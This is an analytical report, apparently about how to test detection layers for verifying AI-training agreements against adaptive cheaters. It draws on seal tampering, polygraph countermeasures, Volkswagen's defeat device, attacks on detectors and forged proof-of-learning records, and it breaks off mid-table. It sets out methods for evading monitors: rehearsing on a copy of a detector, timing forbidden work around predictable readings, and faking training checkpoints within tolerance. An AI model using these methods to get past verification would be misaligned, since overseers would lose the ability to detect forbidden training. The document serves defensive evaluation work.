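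Roger Johnston led a team whose job was trying to defeat tamper-indicating seals, first at Los Alamos National Laboratory and later at Argonne National Laboratory, both part of the US Department of Energy. By the time Johnston published *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* in 2005, the team had spent 13 years on the subject, assessed hundreds of seals and cargo security programs, and advised more than two dozen government agencies and companies.

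Argonne National Laboratory's *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals* covers 244 seals, from simple mechanical to high-tech electronic, whose prices differ by a factor of up to 10,000. More than half were in use for critical purposes, and about 19%, or roughly 46 seals, played a role in nuclear safeguards. The team measured how long one well-practiced person, working alone with only low-tech methods, took to defeat a seal. A state could supply an expensive laboratory or a large team, so the results may understate what a state could do.

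Johnston concluded that every seal can be defeated. In *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals* (2006), he adds that manufacturers, vendors and users typically overestimate, often greatly, how hard their seals are to defeat. This gap between people's beliefs and a test is weak evidence of how a static test would have turned out, because the team's published measure covers only people who had practiced the attack. A comparison would also need results from novices on the same seals.

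The time needed to defeat a seal does not measure how likely inspectors are to detect the attack. To measure detection probability and the false-alarm rate, testers would have to mix attacked and untouched seals and give them to inspectors who did not know which were which.

A thief who has a few minutes alone with a shipping container must work quickly, but a treaty evader usually controls the building and may have months between inspections, so a slow method can work as well as a fast one. A Pentagon test official similarly told GAO that an attacker who can spend months on a system does not care whether breaking a password takes hours or days.

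Los Alamos National Laboratory pointed out that seals are only one part of a security program, and that defeating one does not necessarily mean the program has failed. For example, a camera may record the person who opened the seal. In *Nuclear Safeguards and Security* (2005), Johnston, Jon Warner and colleagues recommended that those responsible for safeguards use adversarial assessments, in which testers look for weaknesses as an attacker would.

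### Lie detectors and trained subjects

The polygraph is the only case here in which researchers deliberately tested the same defense against both trained and untrained evaders. It records bodily reactions such as breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions. In the control-question test, the examiner compares a person's reactions to questions about a crime with their reactions to other uncomfortable questions. A guilty person who can influence either set of reactions may therefore be able to pass.

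Honts et al. (1994), in *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of Polygraph Tests*, recruited 120 people from the general community. Twenty were innocent, and the other 100 were guilty of a mock crime. The researchers trained 80 of the guilty subjects in a physical or mental countermeasure and left the other 20 untrained. An examiner then tested everyone with the techniques that real investigators use. This design gives a verifier separate detection probabilities for untrained and trained violators, and a false-alarm rate from the innocent group.

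In this and similar experiments by Honts and his colleagues, about half of the guilty subjects who had received expert training in countermeasures beat the test. The training imitated what a hostile intelligence service might give its officers. The test therefore had at best about a 50% chance of detecting a trained person, and better training or a countermeasure that the researchers did not try could lower that chance further.

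The experiment is stronger evidence that a gap exists than of how large it is. With only 20 untrained guilty subjects, the measured rate has a 95% margin of error of up to about 22 percentage points, compared with about 11 points for the 80 trained subjects. A mock crime also has lower stakes than a real interrogation, which may affect trained and untrained people differently.

Researchers also studied the concealed knowledge test, in which the examiner looks for signs that a person recognizes details only the culprit would know. *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of the Concealed Knowledge Test* reports an experiment with 40 subjects, all of whom could earn money by passing. Some of those who knew the details of the mock crime also learned how the test works and trained in a mental or physical countermeasure, while others did not. Both kinds of countermeasure made the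 test less accurate, and the physical kind had the larger effect. A verifier who had tried only the mental kind would have overestimated the test's worst-case accuracy.

People without training may also try to beat the test. In *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures on the Physiological Detection of Deception*, Honts, Raskin and colleagues (1988) studied 65 subjects in four mock-crime experiments. Of the guilty subjects, 60% reported using countermeasures they had devised themselves. Because many people in an untrained group like this one are already trying to pass, comparing them with a trained group mostly measures the added effect of expert knowledge and coaching.

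Most published accuracy figures for the polygraph exclude people trained to evade it. The main statistical review in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) covers people who had no training in countermeasures. The council was mainly interested in screening, where agencies test their staff to find people such as spies. Accuracy figures for untrained people may fit an ordinary employee with something to hide, but a foreign agent has a strong reason to train and may have help from an intelligence service.

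### When the inspected party knows the test

In the cases so far, the attacker could choose a strategy and the defender had to respond. US emissions testing of new cars reversed this order. Regulators used a fixed laboratory procedure, and manufacturers knew what it involved.

Volkswagen put software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The first notice of violation covered four-cylinder diesels from model years 2009 to 2015, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Volkswagen could cheat the tests even though the instruments measured the exhaust correctly,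 because the software could distinguish a test from ordinary driving.

The scheme came to light after researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, tested Volkswagen diesels in actual use in 2014 and found high emissions. Regulators demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second set of engine settings for certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The EPA told manufacturers that it would add evaluations to look for such software, as Vehicle Service Pros reported in *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015).

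The Volkswagen case compares two tests of the same violation. The cars passed the test that Volkswagen could predict, but measurements of their emissions on the road revealed the violation. The factor of 40 is a difference in pollution, however, and cannot be converted into a difference in detection probability. A data-center operator could exploit a verifier's predictable schedule in the same way, by running the declared workload whenever the verifier takes readings and the forbidden one at other times.

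An exercise can also become too easy because the defenders know what is coming. The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stores enriched uranium for the US nuclear weapons program, and its guards regularly defend it against mock attacks. A live exercise there cost $50,000 to $85,000, so the site simulated attacks on a computer and staged only selected ones. Before an exercise in June 2003, the simulations predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of the four scenarios. The guards won all four, which made the site manager suspicious.

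The Energy Department's inspector general investigated and published the findings in *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004). Two guards who were due to take part in the test had watched the simulations the day before. Both denied that this had affected their actions or their directions to others. The inspector general still judged the test results unreliable, because anyone who had seen the simulations could tell from certain events which attack was beginning.

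The difference between two predicted losses and no actual ones is not a reliable measure of how much the advance knowledge helped, because the prediction came from a computer simulation and the result from a live exercise, and there were only four scenarios. The simulation may have underestimated the guards. It was mainly useful here as a warning sign, since four wins might otherwise have looked like a good result.

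The inspectors interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, and several described similar practices going back to the mid-1980s. Some said that managers had told guards in advance which building and wall the attackers would target. Others said that managers had replaced scheduled guards with better-prepared ones, or had kept six or seven extra armed guards on standby. Interviewees also described guards disabling the laser equipment that registers when someone has been shot.

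The inspectors found this testimony credible but could not find documents to support or refute it. Two employees of Wackenhut, the company that supplied the guards, denied passing on controlled information. They said the company trained its guards on the site's weakest points, which the exercises also targeted, and that some guards might have mistaken this for a leak. Wackenhut did acknowledge that standby guards had been used in the past. It had since required each exercise to start with the guards wherever they were at a given moment. The inspector general also asked the department to consider whether one company should both help plan the exercises and defend the site in them.

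Test material leaked at the same site nine years later. After a security breach in July 2012, the department sent inspectors to test the guards' skills and knowledge. The night before a written test, an inspector found a copy of it in one of the guard company's patrol cars, and the department canceled the test and rewrote it. According to Oak Ridge Today (2012), the inspection office had emailed the test to the site's operating contractor for review. The contractor forwarded it to a manager at the guard company who was not authorized to have it, and the manager sent it to two more officers. In *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012), the inspector general found no evidence of cheating but questioned some of the testimony.

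Leaks like these can raise a measured detection rate even when the mock attackers are skilled, because the defenders are better prepared than usual. If the operators whose intrusion detector was always red had known a test was coming, they would probably have investigated its warnings, and the test would have missed the problem.

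## Deciding what the simulated cheater knows, can rehearse and can spend

The worst-case detection probability is the minimum over the strategies available to the evader, so a tester must first decide what those are. A threat model records that decision by stating what the evader wants, knows, can do and can spend. The tester should write it before the test, because afterwards it is tempting to dismiss a successful attack as unrealistic.

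### Writing the threat model

Labels such as "white-box" and "black-box" are too vague to define a simulated cheater, as Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues found in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023). In one paper they quote, a black-box attacker has no data resembling the detector's training data. In another, one already has models trained for the same task. The second attacker can rehearse on a copy of the detector, where failure has no consequence. Detection rates against these two attackers are not comparable, so the tester should state separately what the simulated cheater knows, can rehearse and can spend.

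| Element | Assumptions that lower the estimated detection probability | Assumptions that raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A small or slow violation is enough | The evader needs a large result by a deadline |
| Knowledge | The evader knows the whole design | The evader knows only that a layer exists |
| Access | The evader has a copy that shows its score | The evader learns nothing until the verifier makes an accusation |
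| Control of the equipment | The evader can alter or predict the readings | The verifier's hardware prevents both |
| Budget | The evader can afford much more hardware and staff | The evader can afford little beyond the violation itself |
| Time | Long preparation, short observation | Short preparation, long observation |

The evader has more strategies in the middle column than in the right-hand one, so the true worst-case detection probability is the same or lower. The measured probability can still be higher if the tester uses the extra strategies poorly.

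The simulated evader's goal has to include completing the violation as well as avoiding detection. If a tester counts every missed detection as a success for the evader, even when the hidden training produced nothing useful, the estimated detection probability will be too low. Only one disguise beat the power-meter detector of Kimpson and colleagues. It did not slow the chips down, but in small-scale training the operator needed 93% to 267% more computation to get an equally good model. A threat model that caps extra computation at 50% rules out this disguise, which raises the estimate. An evader with four times the computation needed for undisguised training could use it.

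Nasr and colleagues group attackers by their access to the model. Some can see its internals, some can submit inputs and see its scores, and some see only the final output. Scores help attackers tell whether a failed attempt came close.

In the AI cases, the evader owns the building, the chips and the power supply. The tester has to decide whether the evader can also change what a sensor measures, delay its messages or predict when it takes readings. Assuming that the hardware is tamper-proof raises the estimated detection probability, and that assumption needs to be tested separately because seals have fared poorly.

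Researchers disagree most about the attacker's budget. Nasr and colleagues allow the attacker a great deal of computation because they want to know whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break. They accept a defense that would take more computation to break than current technology can deliver, but not one that a cluster of graphics chips can break in 24 hours. Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to count the cost of an attack, including people's time. They found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and only three gave a cost in money.

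Researchers more often count queries, the inputs an attacker submits, but this can mislead. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last of the leading teams to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. A verifier can use a test with a generous budget to learn whether the layer can fail, and one that accounts for the resources an attack requires to learn which evaders the layer would still stop.

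### Assuming that the evader knows the design

In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out rules for military ciphers. One, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains the whole system, as long as the key remains secret. Another is that users should be able to change the key at will. An army may need months to replace a lost codebook or machine, but it can issue a new key the same day. Nasr and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs for the assumption that an attacker knows how a defense works.

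The principle suits verification because a layer's design is hard to keep secret. The parties negotiate over it, and the host will want to examine any device before letting it into a sensitive site. A tester who assumes that the evader knows the design gets a lower estimate of detection probability, but the estimate still holds if the design leaks.

A secret also has to be hard to work out. A trained detector's parameters are a poor secret, since Carlini and Wagner's attackers succeeded by training a substitute detector on similar data. A freshly drawn random number is much better, because knowing the design doesn't help anyone predict it. The verifier's random choice of which checks to run can also serve as the secret.

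### A secret signal in a control system

In *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes*, Porter, Joshi and colleagues (2018) tested a secret of this kind on a Segway robot that drove itself down a corridor. A controller read the robot's position and corrected its steering. The controller also predicted each reading, and three standard detectors raised an alarm when the gaps between prediction and reading became too large. An attacker who altered the readings could mislead the controller about the robot's position.

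The fourth detector used dynamic watermarking. The controller added a small, secret random signal to its commands, which made the robot wobble slightly. The predictions accounted for this wobble, so the gaps between predicted and genuine readings were uncorrelated with the signal. Forged readings lacked the wobble, which made the gaps correlate with the signal, and the detector tested for that correlation.

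The researchers tried two attacks:

- The weaker attack added a little random noise to the readings. The attacker needed to be able to alter them but did not have to know anything about the robot.
- The stronger attack replaced the readings with those of a simulated robot. The attacker needed a good model of the robot, its controller and its usual noise, and chose the simulated noise so that the gaps would look normal. The attacker did not know the secret signal, and the simulation left it out.

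With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the detectors raised alarms at these rates:

| Detector | Random noise | Simulated readings |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the latest gap (chi-squared test) | 69% | 3% |
| Running total of gaps | 98–99% | 0% |
| Moving average of gaps | 51–62% | 3% |
| Secret signal | 100% | 98–100% |

The ranges cover three settings of each detector. The first detector's detection rate fell from 69% to 3%, which is below its false-alarm rate, so the robot under attack set off fewer alarms than one that was not under attack. Porter and colleagues suggest that they had set the alarm thresholds high because the real gaps were more irregular than the simulated ones.

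These percentages are shares of time steps with an alarm, not shares of attacks caught, and each attack had only ten runs with the secret signal and ten without. The signal also raised the robot's average position error from 2.6 to 5.1 centimeters, although the robot could still follow its lane.

A more serious limit on the 98% figure is that neither attacker tried to discover or cancel the secret signal. The simulated readings were an adaptive attack on the three standard detectors but closer to a static test of the signal, so the worst-case detection probability is at most 98%.

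Rubio-Hernan, Rodolfo-Mejias and Garcia-Alfaro (2017), in *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems From Theory to Testbeds and Validation*, tested attackers who did try to cancel such a signal. Their controller steered a Lego car over a network, and the attacker could intercept every message. They ran each attack 75 times. The detection rate was 40% for an attacker who simply replayed old readings. It was 18% and 12% for two others who first listened, worked out how the car responded to commands, and then forged readings to cancel the signal's effect, with false alarms below 2%. A signal whose statistical properties changed over time was only slightly harder to evade.

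The results of Rubio-Hernan and colleagues show that a random signal can fail as a secret if the evader can watch its effects. The Segway's 98% would not necessarily fall to 12%, because the two experiments used different detectors and the researchers suspect that imprecise sensors held down even the 40%. In a data center, the operator would carry out or at least observe most of what the verifier asked the machines to do, so a secret signal would help only if the operator could not work it out in time to prepare matching readings.

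The learning attackers were easiest to detect at the start, while they were still matching their forgeries to the real readings. When the detector caught them, it took 6 to 10 seconds on average, compared with 19 seconds for the replayed readings. An attacker who had practiced this matching elsewhere might have avoided some of these alarms.

### What a copy of the detector is worth

Suppose a layer catches 98% of the variants of some disguise, and an evader with an exact copy tries 100 variants on it. If each variant has an independent 2% chance of being one that passes, then:

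chance of finding at least one that passes = 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

An evader without a copy of the layer has to make the first attempt live, and the layer catches that attempt 98% of the time. An evader with a copy can test up to 100 variants on it first and go live with one that passes. If this evader uses an untested variant whenever all 100 fail, the layer catches the evader about 13% of the time. A static test would give 98% for both evaders.

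The number of trials can easily exceed 100. Nasr and colleagues mention an automated attack on language models that makes 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to produce one short piece of text. With that many independent trials, an evader would have a 92% chance of getting at least one variant past a layer that catches 99.999% of them.

The calculation assumes that a variant which passes once will always pass. If the 98% detection rate came entirely from sensor noise, every variant would have a 2% chance of passing each time, and rehearsal would be worthless because success on the copy would not predict success in the live attempt. A real layer probably falls somewhere between these two cases, and an evader can estimate how reliably a successful variant passes by running it on the copy several more times.

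Independence is also a strong assumption, because variants of one disguise tend to fail for the same reason. Suppose the 100 variants fall into ten families, and all the variants in a family pass or fail together. The evader then has only ten independent attempts, and the probability of success drops to 18%. The verifier may also not know whether the layer has a weakness. If there is a 90% chance that it catches everything and a 10% chance that it catches only 80% of variants, the average detection rate is still 98%. The evader would then succeed about 10% of the time, and trying thousands more variants would barely help.

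Dependence between variants can also help the evader. If the copy shows a score, the evader can use near misses to choose what to try next, and this guided search can succeed much sooner than 100 independent guesses. So the 87% is neither an upper nor a lower limit.

The copy may also differ from the deployed detector. Let *q* be the chance that a variant which passed on the copy also passes the real layer. For the evader with 100 independent trials, who gambles on an untested variant if all of them fail, the results are:

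| *q* | Detection probability of the live attempt |
|---|---|
| 100% (exact copy) | 13% |
| 50% | 56% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 2% (the copy is no guide) | 98% |

Even a poor copy helps the evader, whose chance of getting through rises from 2% to about 9% when *q* is only 10%. A careful evader can also raise *q* by choosing a variant that passes by a wide margin or on several different copies.

Some layers are easier to copy than others. Any operator can put a power meter on its own supply or read the counters in its own Nvidia chips. The verifier's software and alarm threshold are harder to obtain, and the verifier can change them after installation, which lowers *q*. The verifier can also delay its response to an alarm so the evader does not know which attempt triggered the alarm. If the threat model assumes the evader has no copy, the tester should say what would prevent the evader from building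 one.

### The case against an all-knowing evader

Many security practitioners doubt that such attackers exist outside research papers. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then looked at a commercial detector of phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. Among the rest, they found simple tricks that were decades old and still worked.

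Real attackers also face more than one detector. Facebook's spam filter has four layers, some of which use no machine learning, and the first ones block anyone who submits many trial messages. Its final response is delayed and combines all the layers, so a spammer learns little from a failure. Attackers who can make money by simpler means have little reason to study a detector closely. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that defenses which stop only poorly informed attackers have value, because such attackers are more common. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case for network intrusion detectors, which outsiders cannot normally query or inspect.

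The TSA has made a related argument about tests of its airport screening. *Red Team agents use disguises, ingenuity to expose TSA vulnerabilities* (Los Angeles Times, 2015) reports that the agency's red team had run more than 6,000 tests in recent years. In 2013 the agency's head, John Pistole, told Congress that the testers were "super-terrorists" who knew exactly what the equipment could do and what procedures the screeners followed. He said they could hide things in ways that "not even the best terrorists" could manage. He drew the same distinction in a radio interview published by KVNF (2015). If he was right, the failure rate in these tests overstated the risk from actual terrorists.

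After the inspector general's covert tests, Peter Neffenger, the head of the TSA, told Congress that he was "greatly disturbed" by the failure rate (*Statement of Peter Neffenger*, 2015). He also said that the tests had covered only one segment of aviation security and that the system as a whole, which includes terrorist watchlist checks and armed air marshals, remained effective.

### Why the objection is weaker for a treaty

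Some of these arguments have weaknesses. The phishing sample contained only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it left out any page that the detector confidently accepted. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that real attackers don't use gradients. Attackers may not need gradients anyway, because, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out, they could make random changes and keep whichever work best.

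Pistole's description of his own red team does not fit the inspector general's tests. Roth (2015), in *TSA*, testified at the same hearing as Neffenger that auditors "without any special knowledge or training" ran those tests at eight airports, with consistently poor results. By his account, expert knowledge does not explain the failures. The TSA also had a reason to make its own tests hard. In March 2013, the month of Pistole's testimony, it wrote on its blog that "the adversary innovates", according to Good Morning America. A commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations recommends that such tests resemble what a motivated adversary would do.

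Neffenger's point about other layers is fair, but evaders can plan around those too. According to Roth, the intelligence community did not know 17 of the 19 hijackers of September 11, 2001, and the plotters had recruited many of them for that reason. Recruiting unknown people was an adaptive strategy against watchlists that required no mathematics.

The evader in an AI agreement may be a state, whose incentives and resources differ greatly from a phisher's. A phisher who meets a good filter can move on to another target, but a state that wants a forbidden model has to get past the layers it agreed to. Its negotiators will have discussed how the layers work, and its engineers may have installed or examined the devices. It can build a copy of its own facility and spend months on the problem. The frequency of crude attacks among millions of criminals is therefore weak evidence of what such a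 state would do.

A state's resources have limits. Each person who works on a hidden project could become a whistleblower, and a large rehearsal site might attract attention. The threat model can include these limits if the tester explains them. An agreement may also cover companies that know little about the verifier's methods, and the static estimate may be the better guide for them.

### Putting a date on the budget

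An assumed budget goes out of date because the price of searching for an evasion strategy changes. Suppose an evader can afford 100 independent trials on an exact copy of a detection layer that catches 99.9% of variants. The chance of finding a variant that passes is about 10%. If the cost of a trial halves every year, the same money buys 800 trials against the same layer after three years, and the chance rises to 55%.

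AI systems can lower this cost by doing work that used to require experts, as a language model did when it revised attacks for Nasr and colleagues. In 2025, they described existing automated attacks on language models as slow, expensive and needing a lot of tuning, but an evader can put a newer model into the same search without changing the method. A threat model that excludes automated search because the human competitors did better in 2025 may already underestimate evaders.

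Evidence about what real attackers do also goes out of date. The phishing pages are from July 2022, before language models were widely available to write and test variants. *A No-Defense Defense*, published in May 2026, still cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others to support its claim that evidence of intruders using gradients is lacking.

The extra computation that a particular disguise requires can also fall. The 93% to 267% that Kimpson and colleagues measured in 2026 depends on how well a model learns when the amount of work per step varies greatly. A better training method for such conditions would reduce the extra computation, and AI systems may help to find one. The tester should therefore record the date, the AI models used in the search, the number of trials and their cost, and repeat the search when better models become available.

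## Building the attack and judging whether it was strong enough

Once the tester has written the threat model, someone has to search for the strategy with the lowest detection probability. A poor search overestimates that probability, as a static test does, but the error is harder to notice because the tester can truthfully say the attack was adaptive.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found this error throughout their field. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, they re-tested 13 defenses against adversarial examples, all from papers recently accepted at leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all of the designers had tried an adaptive test, which hardly anyone had done in 2017, but all 13 defenses did substantially worse than claimed, and most gave no protection.

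The researchers picked the 13 to illustrate different ideas and reported on all of them, so they did not reach 13 out of 13 by leaving out failures. They sent their findings to the designers. One team did not reply, and all the others agreed that the attacks worked.

None of the attacks needed a new technique. Designers had often tested their defenses with attacks that beat earlier ones, without adapting those attacks to the new defense. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), only two kinds of defense still hold up: adversarial training, which does not carry over from one threat model to another, and defenses with a mathematical proof, which typically covers only changes too small for people to see.

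### Four stages of an attack

Tramèr and colleagues wanted to show how to find an attack, which earlier papers had usually left out. Their method has four stages:

1. Find what the defense relies on. They read each paper and its code and listed reasons why the defense might fail. A complicated defense often depends on one or two of its parts, and an attack on those parts alone is easier to get right.
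2. State an objective, which is the score that the search tries to raise. It has to reward both committing the violation and passing the check.
3. Start with the simplest search that could work, and make it more complicated only if it fails. Faults in a simple search are easier to find.
4. If the attack fails, find out why, then revise the objective or the search method and try again.

The attack's objective is easy to get wrong. Suppose a layer scores every five minutes of power readings and raises an alarm if any score exceeds the threshold. A tester who searches for the disguise with the lowest average score may find one that scores low almost all day but sets off the alarm once. Even a perfect search would fail here, because a lower average doesn't guarantee that every score stays low enough to avoid an alarm. Tramèr and colleagues ran into problems of this kind with five of the 13 defenses.

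### A detector that relied on how attackers usually work

One of the 13 was a detector called The Odds Are Odd. A classifier gives each category a score and picks the category with the highest one. The gap between the top score and another category's score shows how confident the classifier is. The detector measured this gap, then added random noise to the image many times and measured it again:

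alarm score = gap on the image − average gap after adding noise

Noise changes the gap only slightly on a natural image. Images from the usual attacks had high alarm scores for one of two reasons. Some attacks continue until the classifier is far more confident in the wrong label than it would be about a natural image, so the gap is abnormally large before noise is added. Others stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves the image so close to the boundary between the two labels that noise often changes the label again.

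The designers had run an adaptive test, searching for altered images that kept the wrong label when noise was added. That solved the borderline problem but left the classifier too confident, so the attack rarely succeeded. They claimed a detection rate of 71.4% for changes of up to 8 steps per pixel.

Tramèr and colleagues saw that a successful attack would need to produce images with both confidence and resistance to noise typical of natural images. They altered each picture until the classifier's scores for it matched its scores for a natural image from a different category. Every altered picture fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of them. A version of the detector that combined ten kinds of noise caught only 10%, because it needed more lenient thresholds to keep false alarms at the same rate. When the search for alterations also accounted for the noise, the detector caught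 none, though it still flagged some natural images. Another team independently found a very similar attack.

An evader who has recordings of honest operation could use the same objective against other layers. The evader would try to make the forbidden run look like one particular honest recording, rather than suppress each warning sign separately. Whether that is possible depends on how much of what the layer measures is essential to the violation.

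### A defense designed to stall the search

Another of the 13, called k-Winners-Take-All, kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which values are largest, so the classifier's output can change abruptly. The designers intended this to make the gradient at one point of little use for predicting the output a short distance away. They claimed 13.1% accuracy under attack for an ordinary network with this feature, and 50.0% with adversarial training added.

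The defense's designers had run the gradient search for only 20 to 40 steps. They had also tested images prepared on a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest attack that doesn't use the defense's own gradient. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed, because separately trained networks can differ greatly internally. Even the best attacks of this kind usually succeed less than half the time, so they could not have disproved a claim of 50% accuracy.

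Tramèr and colleagues first ran the ordinary search for 400 steps and saw that it found successful images only by luck. They then ran 100 steps, each time averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image to smooth out the jumps. Accuracy fell to 0%, or to 0.16% when the defense was combined with adversarial training. Adversarial training alone does much better than that, so adding the new feature had made a working defense much weaker.

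The successful attack took about two million gradient calculations per image. An evader with a copy of the detector can run all of them beforehand, so they would not add to the risk of the live attempt.

A layer that reports only "alarm" or "no alarm" also provides no gradient for a search to follow. If a search stalls for this reason, the tester can switch to a method that needs only the layer's outputs. Tramèr and colleagues note that such methods can do as well as gradient-based ones if the tester runs them long enough.

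### Rechecking a training run from saved copies

Some verification methods check training after it has finished. The developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals and records which data went into each step. The verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the steps that followed it, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a scheme of this kind.

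They designed it mainly for ownership disputes and for training that a model's owner has outsourced. Their evader has stolen a finished model and wants a false training record to go with it. The attack counts as cheating only if producing the record takes fewer resources than honest training would. This condition would not suit a treaty, since a state might gladly use more resources than training requires to produce a record that concealed what it had done.

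Repeating a step does not give exactly the same numbers, because different hardware and software round the results differently. These small differences build up. Jia and colleagues trained a small image classifier for 78,000 steps and expressed the error as a share of the distance between two independently trained models. After one repeated step, the error was about 0.1%. After the whole run, it was 95.5%, so the repeated run was almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. The verifier therefore has to recheck short stretches and accept a result if:

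distance between recomputed and recorded checkpoint ≤ tolerance

The tolerance has to be larger than the error in an honest repetition and smaller than the distance between unrelated models. Software settings that remove some of the randomness reduced the error over the whole run only to 56.9%. They also slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point.

Rechecking the whole training run would take as much computation as the training itself, so the verifier rechecks only a few stretches of it. Jia and colleagues had the verifier sort the stretches in each epoch (one pass through the training data) by how much the model changed and recheck those with the largest changes. Honest training changes the model in small steps, so a large change is more likely to be a sign of cheating.

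They considered four kinds of false record:

- an exact copy of the true record, recreated by retraining
- a different record that is also valid and leads to the same model
- an invalid record that passes the check anyway
- a valid record for a slightly changed model that performs equally well

An evader could produce such a record by working backward from the stolen model, one step at a time. Each backward step takes at least as much computation as a forward one. Taking larger steps to save work soon produced errors too big to pass. Jia and colleagues conjectured, but could not prove, that working backward always takes at least as much computation as training.

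An evader could also join two short, genuine records, one that starts from random numbers and one that ends at a version of the stolen model. The only false step is the jump between them. With 390 steps per epoch, a verifier who rechecked one random step per epoch would have a 1 in 390 chance of finding the jump, but would find it every time by rechecking the largest step of each epoch instead, because the jump was much larger than any honest step.

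That result holds for an evader who doesn't adapt to the selection rule. As Jia and colleagues acknowledge, an evader who knows how many steps the verifier rechecks can add that many large but genuine steps to each epoch. The verifier then rechecks only those steps and misses the jump. They suggest rechecking more steps, adding some random ones and testing the model's performance from time to time. Random checks are weak against a single false step, because the chance of finding it is only the share of steps that the verifier rechecks.

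### Two papers that attacked the check itself

Later in 2021, Zhang, Liu and colleagues looked for records that would pass the check instead of trying to reproduce real training (*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*). Their attacks slightly altered the training images, using much the same method others use to fool classifiers.

They first tried to alter one batch of images so that a single training step would end at the stolen model. This attack failed, with an error of 28% on CIFAR-10, compared with about 3% for an honest record that took the same time to produce. Fang, Jia and colleagues could not make it work either in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022).

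The attack that did work exploited the tolerance. Zhang and colleagues made up a series of checkpoints leading to the stolen model, with each gap smaller than the tolerance. They then altered the images so that training on them hardly changed the model. A verifier who repeats the training from one checkpoint gets a model almost identical to that checkpoint, which is close enough to the next recorded one to pass. If the tolerance is a tenth of the total distance, about ten such gaps are enough to reach the stolen model, although no training ever moved the model along that path.

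A false record needed enough steps to keep the gaps small, but with too many, producing it would have taken longer than honest training. The honest records had 78,000 steps. On CIFAR-10, the attack worked with 1,000 to 4,000 steps. On CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 categories, it worked only with 1,300 to 1,700, though a faster version of the attack worked with 1,500 to 4,000.

The evader also needed to be able to alter the training data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier who already had the original data could easily stop the attack, but in an ownership dispute, the verifier may never have seen that data.

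Fang and colleagues accepted that the scheme was insecure but thought the attack by Zhang and colleagues had beaten only a weak version of it. That version had 100 steps between checkpoints, which requires a generous tolerance. When Fang and colleagues cut both the interval and the tolerance by a factor of ten on CIFAR-100, the attack stopped working. In their view, the verifier should choose the interval and can therefore easily block the attack.

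The setting Zhang and colleagues chose was not unusually lax, because the original paper had presented one checkpoint per epoch, or every 390 steps, as good enough. An interval of ten steps would mean saving 7,800 checkpoints over the run instead of 200. The attack therefore succeeded against a version of the scheme that people might well have used, but it did not show that every version was insecure.

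Fang and colleagues then developed their own attacks, which exploit the tolerance and the choice of steps to recheck. They assume the attacker knows the tolerance, the number of rechecked steps and the rule for choosing them. They report that the attacks work across different settings, take a fraction of the computation that earlier attacks needed, and do not require the original training data. They conclude that nobody can build a provably secure version of the scheme without better understanding how training behaves, including how rounding errors affect it.

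All seven people who designed the 2021 scheme also co-wrote this paper. Their first paper had reported that cheating took as much work as training. They found much stronger attacks once they targeted the tolerance and the selection rule.

### A scheme tested against an evader who knows the rule

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, propose a newer scheme for a customer who pays an outside company to train a model further. It closes some of the openings that the earlier attacks used:

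- The customer fixes the starting model, the data and the training procedure in advance, so the company cannot alter the images afterwards.
- The company has to commit to its checkpoints before a random draw decides which stretches a committee will recheck. It cannot steer the committee toward harmless ones.
- The committee compares gradients instead of the models themselves. It looks at the whole spread of differences, so a large change to a few numbers cannot disappear in a single total.
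- The tolerance comes from honest runs on ten types of chip, multiplied by three for safety.

Su and colleagues first tested four ordinary shortcuts, such as skipping a tenth of each batch or using less precise arithmetic. The check caught every case in the stretches it examined. These cheats were easy to catch because the differences they caused were typically between about 700 and 2.4 million times the tolerance. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether the check would catch an evader who tries to stay just within the tolerance.

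To test such an evader, they assumed that the company knows the rule and wants the model to give particular wrong answers. At each step, it adds a push toward the wrong answer to the normal training update:

altered update = normal update + λ × push toward the wrong answer

The company searches for the largest λ that still passes the check. The researchers made the task easier for the attacker by choosing 100 targets for each model on which its right answer was only narrowly ahead. They also ran the attack against a check that compares overall distance, as the 2021 scheme does:

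| Model | No check | Distance check, every step | Distance check, every 2,000 steps | OVIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
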